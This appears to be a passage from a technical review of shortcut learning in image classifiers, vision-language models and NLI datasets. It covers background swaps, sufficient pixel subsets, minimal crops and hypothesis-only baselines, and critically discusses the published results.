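In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom, Ilyas and Madry (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in the "Mixed-Same" version, and from a randomly chosen class in "Mixed-Rand". Both versions contain cut-and-paste flaws, so comparing a model's accuracy on them isolates the effect of the background's class. When the team chose the worst background for each object, models failed on up to 87.5% of pictures even though they could classify the object correctly. More accurate models tended to depend less on the background.

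Recent models still depend on the background. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training a mid-sized vision transformer on captioned web images. Each is tested with a simple classifier trained on the transformer's output for the original pictures. With SigLIP training, accuracy was 96.4% on the original pictures, 89.4% on Mixed-Same and 78.4% on Mixed-Rand. Seven points of the 18-point drop appear even when the background comes from the right class. The other 11 come from randomizing the background's class, and the corresponding drops for the other two methods were 11 and 12 points. This part of the drop combines two effects, because a random background both removes a helpful cue and usually adds a misleading one.

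### Cues that predict the class equally well

Texture and background differ in how well they predict the class in ordinary photographs, so a model's preference for one might reflect its training data. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2022), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues controlled for this by training networks on images in which several cues each indicated the class perfectly. In drawings of simple figures, for example, colour, shape, size and orientation always agreed. They then tested the networks on images where the cues disagreed. The networks favoured colour in the drawings and ethnicity in photographs of faces, where gender and age had been equally informative. The researchers argued that networks favour simple cues because many more settings of their weights implement a simple cue than a complicated one.

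Suhail and Sethi (2025) used the same design to compare architectures in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*. They added a white 4×4-pixel square to small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, in a different position for each class, and trained CNNs, vision transformers and fully connected networks on them. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the square but much less accurate on images without it. The drop in accuracy was smallest for CNNs and largest for vision transformers, and high learning rates made it larger.

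A follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), added a cue based on brightness. In that study, transformers without positional encodings, which mark where each patch lies, made almost no use of the real content. Such a network can hardly locate a square, so this result probably comes from the brightness cue.

These rankings may not apply to larger models. Vision transformers usually need more data than CNNs to learn object features, and these networks were trained on small datasets. In the shuffling experiment by Burgert and colleagues, a pretrained vision transformer and a well-trained ResNet-50 scored almost the same. On the rearranged pictures of Doshi and colleagues, transformers of the same size differed by 54 points depending on how they were trained. Architecture seems to matter less than training when there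 is plenty of data.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for current vision-language models, which take an image and a written question. The researchers combined photographs of different objects into one image and asked the models which of 16 options best described it. They did not train the models on these conflicting cues. Every class appeared equally often in every cue. More than 54,000 people answered the same questions. The table shows how often people and models chose the first cue, as a percentage of the answers in which they chose an object that was present.

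| Cue chosen | People | Gemma 4 12B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left picture, not right | 51 | 72 | 47 | 53 |
| Top picture, not bottom | 51 | 69 | 35 | 62 |
| Overlapping picture, not the one behind | 60 | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| Green channel, not red or blue | 71 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Coarse detail, not fine | 80 | 44 | 60 | 56 |
| Phase, not amplitude | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
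| Object, not a word written over it | 68 | 93 | 57 | 88 |

Phase and amplitude together describe an image in terms of its frequencies. Phase determines where the edges fall, and amplitude is the strength of each frequency.

The models share few preferences, and some of their preferences disappear when the prompt changes. When told to attend to the written word, all the models in the table named it at least 98% of the time. Asking for fine detail helped much less, raising Gemma 4 12B from 56% to 67%. For a model that follows instructions, a preference measured under one neutral question therefore depends partly on how the question is asked.

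### Objects cropped out of their scenes

Cropping removes the background instead of replacing it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, drew boxes around objects while correcting the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They cut 96,051 tight crops from these boxes, covering 33% of the picture on average. They also made 38,628 expanded crops by enlarging a box in every direction as far as possible without touching another box. These contain only one annotated object but cover 82% of the picture on average. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the full picture in brackets.

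| Model | Full picture | Tight crop, largest object only | All tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 80.6 (−10.8) | 58.0 (−33.5) | 77.8 (−13.6) |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 78.5 (−9.3) | 55.4 (−32.3) | 74.4 (−13.3) |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0 | 82.2 (−6.8) | 71.4 (−17.6) | 78.9 (−10.1) |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 69.8 (−5.6) | 59.7 (−15.7) | 65.8 (−9.6) |

Here, EVA-02 and DINOv3 represent classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, SigLIP2-g represents models that match images to text, and Gemma 4 represents general vision-language models.

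Volkov and colleagues attribute the largest losses to removing scene context, but they also suggest that supervised models do badly because they train on full pictures and rarely see small, tightly cropped objects. The second explanation fits their figures better for much of the loss. A tight crop of the largest object also removes the surroundings, yet EVA-02 loses only 10.8 points on those crops. It loses another 22.7 when the test includes smaller objects. Some of those may be hard to recognise without their surroundings, so missing context may also explain part of this further loss.

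The expanded crops are further evidence that missing context is not the main reason models lose accuracy on crops. They keep most of the picture, yet every model loses more accuracy on them than on tight crops of the largest object. Scoring is a more likely reason. A third of ImageNet's validation pictures have several valid labels, and a model is right on a full picture if it names any of them, but on a crop it has to name the one object inside.

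Going from the full set of tight crops to expanded crops raises accuracy by 20 points for EVA-02 and 6 for Gemma 4. These gains don't measure the effect of context alone, because the expanded set leaves out objects whose boxes overlap others, and its crops need less enlargement to fit the model's input. An object's size within the frame can also matter. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) reports that all twelve networks it covers, including DINOv3, became worse at finding pictures of the same object when the distance to the object differed, though that task is image retrieval, not classification. A cleaner test would show the same objects at the same size and resolution, with their surroundings either intact or blanked out.

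### Tracing a cue through the layers

All these experiments change the picture and observe the answer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, changed the network's internal state instead. They ran the same classifier on two versions of a picture, one with a cue, such as the water behind a bird, and one without it. At a chosen layer in the run with the cue, they replaced the internal values at the cue's positions with the corresponding values from the run without it. The remaining layers then computed an answer from this mixture. Wang and Lu repeated this separately for each layer.

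Two measurements describe the outcome. Locality is the share of the total internal difference between the two runs that lies within the cue's original area. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the answer that the replacement undoes:

$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x_{\text{no cue}})}$$

Here z is the score for the class the network originally predicted, and z_l is that score after the replacement at layer l. Suppose the score is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers it to 5.3, withdrawability is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, withdrawability is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

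Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars. Locality fell before withdrawability in 80% to 89% of cases. Withdrawability then dropped and stayed low in 86% to 93% of cases, typically from a point 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue has spread to other positions, so changing the cue's original area no longer undoes its effect.

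The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, applies only to cues removed partway through the computation. Removing the water from the photograph itself eliminates its influence completely, since withdrawability at the input is 1 by definition. Some loss of withdrawability is unavoidable in a transformer that gives its answer from a separate summary token, because replacing the image patches at the last layer can no longer affect that token. The informative findings are how early the loss begins and that it also occurs in ResNet-50, which averages over all positions at the end.

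Corrections made before the loss gave worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best corrections made after it. Wang and Lu trained an add-on that chooses which layer to correct for each image, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8%. Someone still has to supply a mask showing where the cue is.

### Low frequencies in textured images

A cue can be spread across an image rather than confined to one area. Şirin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, to remove the coarsest patterns step by step. They also removed single bands of these patterns from only the test images, to see how much a trained ResNet-50 depended on each band. Removing the coarsest band lowered accuracy on photographs of ground surfaces by about 28 points, and by 47 when they reduced the images to a quarter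 of their width.

Filtering helped on textured images but raised accuracy by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small object photographs. On galaxy and satellite images, it lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images by about 1% but raised accuracy on corrupted ones by 3% to 7%. The coarse patterns in these images carry real information about the class, so relying on them is not in itself a shortcut.

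Among pretrained models, DINOv2 gained up to 1.5% from filtering ground-surface images, DINOv3 stayed about level at first, and CLIP fell sharply. Şirin and colleagues interpret CLIP's fall as a heavy bias towards low frequencies. But they retrained only the final layer of these models, so CLIP could have fallen partly because the filtered images were unlike those its earlier layers had learned from.

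### How often ordinary pictures contain such cues

Researchers who plant a cue decide how common and reliable it is. Suhail and Sethi's white square matched the class in every training picture, and they leave naturally occurring shortcuts to future work. Wang and Lu kept only pictures in which removing the cue lowered the classifier's score, so their percentages describe cues that the classifier already uses. Such experiments show what a classifier can learn and how strongly the cue then affects its answers.

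The number of errors a classifier makes in use also depends on how often the cue is missing or misleading, as it did for the background-only classifier. Measuring how often that happens requires a count in ordinary data, such as the share of PASCAL VOC's horse pictures with a source tag.

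## Image classifiers shown only a few pixels or a small crop

Researchers who plant or swap a cue have to guess in advance what a classifier might be using. They can avoid guessing by hiding as much of an ordinary image as they can without changing the classifier's answer, then looking at what remains. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. The networks often still predicted the class with almost total confidence when people could make out nothing in the remaining pixels. The team called this overinterpretation.

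### How the search works

A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a minimal set of pixels S for which

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here f_c is the network's confidence in class c, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.99. Carter and colleagues masked a pixel by replacing it with the average value over all images.

Nobody can test every subset, because even a 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture has 2^1024 subsets of pixels. The procedure therefore starts with the whole picture. It temporarily masks each visible pixel in turn, records the classifier's confidence, and then permanently masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked. Then it restores the pixels, from the last one masked to the first, and stops as soon as the confidence reaches the threshold.

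In this invented example, a network classifies a picture of four pixels, A to D, with a confidence of 0.99, and the threshold is 0.9. Each row of the table gives the confidence left after masking one more pixel.

| Visible pixels | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C | Mask D | Masked for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | D |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | – | B |
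| A, C | 0.40 | – | 0.85 | – | C |
| A | 0.10 | – | – | – | A |

The procedure restores A first, which gives a confidence of 0.85 and is not enough. Adding C gives 0.96, so the search ends with A and C. Neither pixel can be dropped, and the same is true of every subset found this way, because each round masks the least harmful pixel, so dropping any other pixel from the final set would lower the confidence at least as much. The set may not be the smallest possible or the only one. If B and D together gave 0.93, they would also be sufficient, and the procedure could find them by masking A and C and starting again.

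For a picture of p pixels, the search needs p(p + 1)/2 runs of the network. That is 10 for the toy picture, about 525,000 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 4 billion for a 299×299 ImageNet picture. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients, which estimate in a single backward pass how masking each pixel would change the confidence. Their version masks the 100 pixels with the most favourable estimates, recomputes the gradient and repeats, which takes about 900 rounds. The resulting subsets are still sufficient, because the procedure checks them on the network, but they may contain unnecessary pixels.

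### Accuracy on a twentieth of the picture

Carter and colleagues studied three types of CNN on CIFAR-10. Among images that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient input subset (SIS) at the same threshold covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels. The size depends on how the network's confidence is scaled. After the researchers recalibrated the networks, the average rose to 2.9% for one, 3.5% for another and 8.3% for the third, for which only 23 images still met the threshold.

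The team then kept only the pixels that backward selection had masked last, which made up 5% of each CIFAR-10 image (51 pixels) and 10% of each ImageNet image. They gave these pixels to the network used to select them and also trained new networks on these pixels alone. For comparison, they trained other networks on randomly chosen pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Whole pictures | Same network, chosen pixels | New network, chosen pixels | New network, random pixels |
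|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the original networks were almost as accurate on the chosen pixels as on whole images, and on average slightly more confident. The ImageNet results were more mixed. Inception v3, an older CNN, lost about 3 points of accuracy on the pixels it had chosen and its retrained copy lost about 6, while the original ResNet50 lost 31.

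Four people classified 100 of the CIFAR-10 subsets with 19.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. People score about 94% on whole CIFAR-10 pictures. The comparison with networks is a little unfair to people, because the procedure picked pixels that suited a network and nobody searched for the 51 pixels that would help a person most. It still shows that the networks were responding to something that people could not see.

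On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the picture to reach 90% confidence, from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. Some of these pixel subsets consisted of recognisable context. The pixels for a pizza lay on the plate and table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. Carter and colleagues found similar subsets for a vision transformer and, on CIFAR-10, for a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

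### Whether the choice of pixels gives away the answer

Carter and colleagues conclude from the retraining experiment that the sparse subsets are valid statistical signals in the benchmarks. But a trained network chose the pixels separately for each training and test picture. The choice itself could easily convey that network's prediction to a second network, since there are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and naming one of ten classes takes less than four bits.

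*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that train two networks together, a selector that picks out the important pixels and a predictor that classifies the picture from those pixels alone. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, one such method reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per picture. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole picture and used the pixel's position as a code for it. To block the code, the researchers trained a separate evaluator on pictures with randomly masked pixels, so that the positions of the visible pixels gave no information about the digit. Given the same single pixels, the evaluator scored 11.4%, close to guessing. Part of that drop may have occurred because the evaluator was trained with about half of each picture visible.

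The selector in that experiment had learned to send a code, whereas SIS has no such aim. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that masks can reveal the class even so. Researchers often test attribution methods, such as the heatmaps that revealed the source tag on horse pictures, by removing the highest-scoring pixels and retraining. Rong and colleagues split the information I that the altered picture x′ carries about the class C into parts:

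$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

M is the mask, the record of which pixels are missing. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixel values add, and the second is what the mask reveals on its own. The third offsets the second when the mask is hard to reconstruct from the altered picture. If every missing pixel has the same fill value, a network can locate the mask exactly, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals counts towards the score.

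Rong and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from one common attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full pictures. To correct this, they fill each missing pixel with a slightly noisy weighted average of its neighbours, which makes the mask much harder to detect. Researchers comparing attribution methods now use this correction, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

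These masks came from gradient-based attributions, so the 80% doesn't carry over directly to SIS. But Carter and colleagues also used a fixed fill value, and they report no test on positions alone. They ran the search on the class the network predicted instead of the true class, so that it would not leak the right answer for misclassified pictures. The search can still leak the prediction, which is right for 92% to 95% of the test pictures.

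Carter and colleagues' own supplementary results, in which they trained each type of network on pixels chosen by another type, point to leakage. A ResNet20 scored 92.5% on whole pictures, but 94.9% when trained and tested on 5% subsets chosen by a ResNet18. On corrupted pictures, its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 75.1%. In both cases it matched the accuracy of the ResNet18 that had chosen the pixels. When the roles were reversed, the ResNet18 fell to 92.5%, the same as the ResNet20. Carter and colleagues take this as support for their view, because the subsets evidently work for any architecture. A simpler explanation is that the new network learned to recover the old one's predictions, since it is hard to see how else it could do better with 5% of a picture than with all of it.

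On ImageNet, a retrained Inception v3 included the right class among its top five guesses for 83.7% of pictures with chosen pixels and 85.4% with random pixels. The chosen pixels improved the first guess but slightly lowered top-five accuracy, as one would expect if they mainly conveyed the original network's first choice. For ResNet50, however, the chosen pixels kept a small lead in top-five accuracy.

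One ResNet18 classified the pixel subsets it had chosen with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained on the same data reached only 25.8% on them, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. If the pixels carried a general signal for the class, other networks should recognise it. Carter and colleagues answer that CIFAR-10 contains many different signals and that each network learns its own. The low figures fit that account, but they are also consistent with pixels that encode the class in a way specific to the first network, which other networks could learn only through retraining. Networks trained on whole images score about 10% on random 5% subsets, so 26% to 29% does indicate some shared signal, though a weak one.

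Neither retraining nor transfer can therefore separate the two interpretations. A better test would show the chosen subsets to the networks already trained on random 5% subsets. Those networks could not have learned a code, so high accuracy would have to come from the pixel values. The values could still mislead, because a search can make a picture look like a ship by keeping only its blue pixels. A network trained on the positions alone would show how much information the mask carries.

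The positions of randomly chosen pixels don't depend on the picture, so they give the classifier no information about its class. The accuracies of 50% to 54% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on ImageNet must therefore come from the pixels' values, but they are poor evidence of overinterpretation. A random tenth of an ImageNet picture has as many pixels as a 95×95 thumbnail, and people can recognise objects at much lower resolutions than that. Carter and colleagues did not test people on random subsets of pixels.

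The leakage objection does not affect the first finding, that a network trained on whole pictures can, without retraining, be 99% confident from about 25 pixels. How much this reveals about its behaviour on whole pictures is less certain. The kept pixels are genuine, but a picture with 98% of its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training set, and the search tried a great many maskings to find one that kept the confidence high.

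### Subset size and wrong answers

Carter and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, both at every confidence threshold they tried and on corrupted pictures. The networks were less confident when they were wrong, but this can't explain the smaller subsets, because a less confident network should need more pixels to reach a given threshold. The researchers suggest that reliance on sparse patterns causes some of the errors.

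The opposite pattern appears in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025), which compared 15 ImageNet models on 1,000 pictures. The search hides large blocks of the picture, keeps the combinations that still give the original answer and divides those into smaller blocks. It then ranks the pixels and restores them until the model again ranks the original class first. On average, the models needed between 5% and 25% of the picture. They needed 2.6 percentage points more for wrong answers than for right ones.

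The two studies define sufficiency differently. Kelly and colleagues require only that the model still rank the same class first, however low its confidence, and they include pictures the model was unsure about. When a second class is close behind, the model may need more pixels to keep ranking its first choice highest. Carter and colleagues looked only at pictures that the network had classified with confidence above the threshold, so all the errors they studied were confident. Small subsets may therefore be typical of confident mistakes on CIFAR-10 but not of mistakes in general. Kelly and colleagues propose using subset size to check individual answers, but a difference of 2.6 points is small compared with the variation between models.

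It is also unclear whether a small subset is a bad sign. The smallest ones in this comparison belonged to large ConvNeXt and EVA models, which were among the most accurate. Kelly and colleagues call such models "myopic" and suspect overfitting, but they also note that subset size seems to indicate how well a model copes with masked pictures. People can also recognise a peacock from just a patch of feathers. The method Kelly and colleagues use usually finds pixels on or overlapping the object, according to earlier studies they cite, while many of the ImageNet subsets that Carter and colleagues found lay outside it. The content of a subset matters more than its size for judging overinterpretation.

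Different models also rely on different parts of a picture. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between the pixel sets of the best model of each type, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete agreement, and found values between 0.14 and 0.30. The best models all classified one picture of a grey fox as a hyena, and none of their pixel sets included the black-tipped tail that people use to identify it as a fox. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) likewise reports that a ResNet50 and a small Swin transformer needed far fewer pixels than MobileNet, a compact CNN, on three datasets.

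### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies, an ensemble and input dropout. The ensemble averaged the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting weights. Input dropout removed a random fifth of the pixels from each picture during both training and testing. Both remedies made the sufficient subsets larger. The table shows per cent accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, on a version with artificial damage such as noise and blur, and on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected pictures.

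| Network | Ordinary test set | Corrupted pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| ResNet20, input dropout | 91.0 | 75.5 | 81.9 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| ResNet18, input dropout | 94.2 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
| ResNet18, ensemble of five | 96.1 | 77.0 | 90.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 74.1 | 86.2 |
| VGG16, input dropout | 91.1 | 80.4 | 81.0 |

The ensemble improved every score by one or two points. Input dropout raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 5 to 6 points but lowered it by 1 to 3 points on the ordinary test set and by 2 to 5 points on the new pictures. If dropout had made the networks rely on the objects instead of spurious patterns, it should have raised accuracy on the new pictures too. It may mostly have trained them to tolerate noise, since missing pixels are a kind of corruption.

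Needing a larger subset of pixels is also weak evidence that a classifier relies on better features. Each network in an ensemble responds to different pixels, so their average reaches high confidence only when pixels for several networks are visible. Five networks would therefore need a larger subset than one even if they all relied on backgrounds. Carter and colleagues regard both remedies as partial and say that removing the problem would require better training data.

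### Borders, backgrounds and blacked-out objects

On ImageNet, the sufficient subsets clustered along the edges of the picture, although the objects are usually near the middle. Carter and colleagues infer that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. But the clustering depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version of the search also produced subsets concentrated at the edges, but the exact version did not for ResNet18. For ResNet20, the exact version favoured the bottom edge only because of how it broke ties between pixels, and breaking ties at random moved the selected pixels towards the centre. The sufficient subsets show that border pixels can be enough for a confident answer, but not that the network uses the border when the whole picture is visible.

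A simpler test is to train a classifier on the same region of every picture, such as one corner. The region's position is the same for every class, so it can't reveal the class. If accuracy is above chance, the region itself must contain a cue, like the source tags in the lower left corner of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures. Even a corner that looks blank could differ between classes in brightness or noise if the pictures came from different cameras.

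Results are harder to interpret when the object is blacked out, because a black silhouette keeps the object's outline and a black rectangle shows its size and position. A classifier that scores well on such pictures may be relying on the mask. Researchers could reduce this problem by using masks of one size, or by covering each object with a mask from a different picture. *Mask of Truth* (2025) applies masks to chest X-rays and to eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, and reports a possible spurious correlation in one eye dataset, Chákṣu.

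### Minimal images

A crop keeps neighbouring pixels together, so unlike a scattered subset it can contain a recognisable part of an object. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues looked for the smallest crops that people can recognise. They cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that recognition dropped sharply at the last step rather than gradually. The difference in recognition rate between the smallest recognisable crop and the largest unrecognisable one, called the recognition gap, averaged 0.71, or 71 percentage points. For computer vision models on the same crops, the gap was 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the models lacked.

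However, the crops came from a search for the point where people fail. A model may have a sharp limit at a different size or place, and testing it at the human limit would miss that. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore searched for the networks' own limits. They tested three CNNs on every square crop of a given size in 500 ImageNet pictures, and compared each crop with versions shifted by one pixel or shrunk by two. A crop counted as fragile if such a change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Both directions were about equally common.

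At every crop size, changes that people can barely see could flip the result for some crops. For a ResNet, shrinking the crop by two pixels could do this for almost 2% of crops whose sides were 80% as long as the picture's shorter side, and for almost 8% of crops whose sides were 20% as long. About 0.4% of these smaller crops flipped whichever way the researchers shrank them, which is the closest equivalent to a human minimal image. Shifting the crop by one row or column gave the same pattern.

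An answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses, so a flip from right to wrong could mean only that the true class had moved from fifth place to sixth. But Srivastava and colleagues also mapped the network's confidence in the true class and found frequent sharp drops between neighbouring crops.

They then tested remedies on CIFAR-10. Training on crops reduced the number of fragile crops, as did standard regularisation methods, of which dropout helped most, but many remained. The researchers also checked whether the effect came from a known weakness of CNNs, whose answers can change when an object moves slightly within the frame. They placed each picture on a black background and moved it one pixel at a time. With pooling over the whole image, which keeps only the strongest response to each feature wherever it occurs, the answer stayed the same for about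 90% of positions. This pooling hardly reduced the number of fragile crops, so the weakness did not explain the effect. Shifting a crop also changes its content, because it removes a line of pixels on one side and adds another on the opposite side.

Fragility shows that a classifier's answer can depend on a strip of pixels that people would ignore. That strip may be part of the object or its surroundings, so fragility alone doesn't identify a spurious cue. Most fragile crops lay within the object, but some contained only background.

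Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, looked for the sharp drop in recognition that Ullman and colleagues had seen in people. They trained networks to classify a picture from its single most informative square patch, using patches from 32×32 down to 2×2 pixels in steps of two. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the right class fell by more than 0.5 in a single step, whereas an even decline over the 15 steps would have been less than 0.07 per step. Sharp drops are therefore not unique to people. However, they trained a separate network for each patch size, so some of these drops may reflect differences between two networks.

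### Tests on current models

Recent tests on vision-language models tend to conceal an object or remove part of it rather than search for sufficient subsets. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) had people and models choose from the same ten options to identify an object in composite images, where other content competes with it. On 498 images, people averaged 69.9%, gpt-6-luna 51.6% and gemini-3.8-flash 79.3%. *GestaltBench* (2026) requires combining local cues into a target that another image conceals. On 16 held-out challenges, people scored 66.07% and three vision-language models averaged 20.83%. The two results don't conflict, because *GestaltBench* used so few challenges and the two papers tested different models. But they rule out any general statement that current models are better or worse than people at recognising an object from incomplete evidence.

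*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removes an essential part of an object from each of 452 real photographs and asks models whether that part is visible. The models often answered that it was. The rest of the object was enough for them to report the missing part, which is similar to how a sufficient subset works. The question was about what the picture shows, not what a person could assume without looking, such as that a bicycle has both wheels.

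*Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) tested whether ResNets and vision transformers could tell closed squares from squares with a one-pixel gap, a task in which a single pixel determines the class. The models did well on small images, but their accuracy fell to chance beyond a certain image size. Larger models and more training data raised that limit but did not remove it.

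## Tests that withhold the premise, the passage or the picture

A model can guess that a bicycle has two wheels without the photograph. Partial-input tests measure how well a model scores on a whole benchmark with such guesses. Researchers withhold the same part of every example, such as the picture, so the removal itself gives no clue to the answer. When a test keeps only a sparse subset of pixels, the choice of pixels may give such a clue.

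If the remaining part carried no information about the recorded answers, a classifier trained on it could do better on new examples than always giving the most common answer only by luck. A score clearly above that baseline therefore shows that the remaining part contains information about the answers. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that such a score doesn't show which cue is responsible.

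### The hypothesis without the premise

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The question makes no sense without the premise. Yet in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypotheses, and it got well over half the answers right. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI.

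| Test set | Most common class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2 | 52.3 |

The hypotheses reveal their labels because of how crowd workers wrote them. Workers saw a premise and had to write one sentence for each class. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence was that there were at least three people on the dock, the neutral one was that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for them. Workers often made a sentence vaguer for an entailment, added a purpose for a neutral sentence, and negated something for a contradiction. As a result, both the words in a hypothesis and its length hint at its class. In SNLI, about half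 of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten NLI datasets and did significantly better than always guessing the most common class on six. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models, now partly to reduce reliance on such cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one built on ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

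Gururangan and colleagues also asked how much clues to the label in the hypothesis had helped models given both the premise and the hypothesis. They called a test example "Easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier labeled it correctly and "Hard" if it did not. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. They concluded that most of such models' success comes from Easy examples and that the models rely heavily on the clues in the hypothesis.

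The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Easy examples supplied about 72% of the model's correct answers, but they also made up 67% of the test. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the Hard part, so this one must have used the premise a good deal. The 21-point gap suggests some reliance on the hypothesis, but part of it may arise because the examples a word-counting classifier gets wrong could also be harder in other ways.

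### Missing passages, shortened questions and bare options

Reading-comprehension tests give a model a passage and a question about it. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, used five popular datasets to train some models on only the passage and others on only the question. Both kinds often did surprisingly well. On bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories, models that never saw the question scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, and sometimes matched models given both. The matches are stronger evidence, because some of the tasks have yes-or-no answers, for which 50% is only chance. On another dataset, CBT, a model needed only the last of each story's 20 sentences to reach comparable accuracy. SQuAD and CNN seemed better constructed.

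Input reduction removes words one at a time instead of withholding a whole part of the input. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took a model trained on complete inputs and repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important to its prediction, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People became less accurate on the shortened texts.

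The model still had the passage in that example, so it may have picked a phrase only because it looked like an answer. A one-word question, like a sparse subset of pixels, is also unlike anything in the training data, so the method measures the model's confidence on strange inputs more than leaks in the dataset. Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence and oversensitivity to small changes, and trained models to be less certain on shortened inputs.

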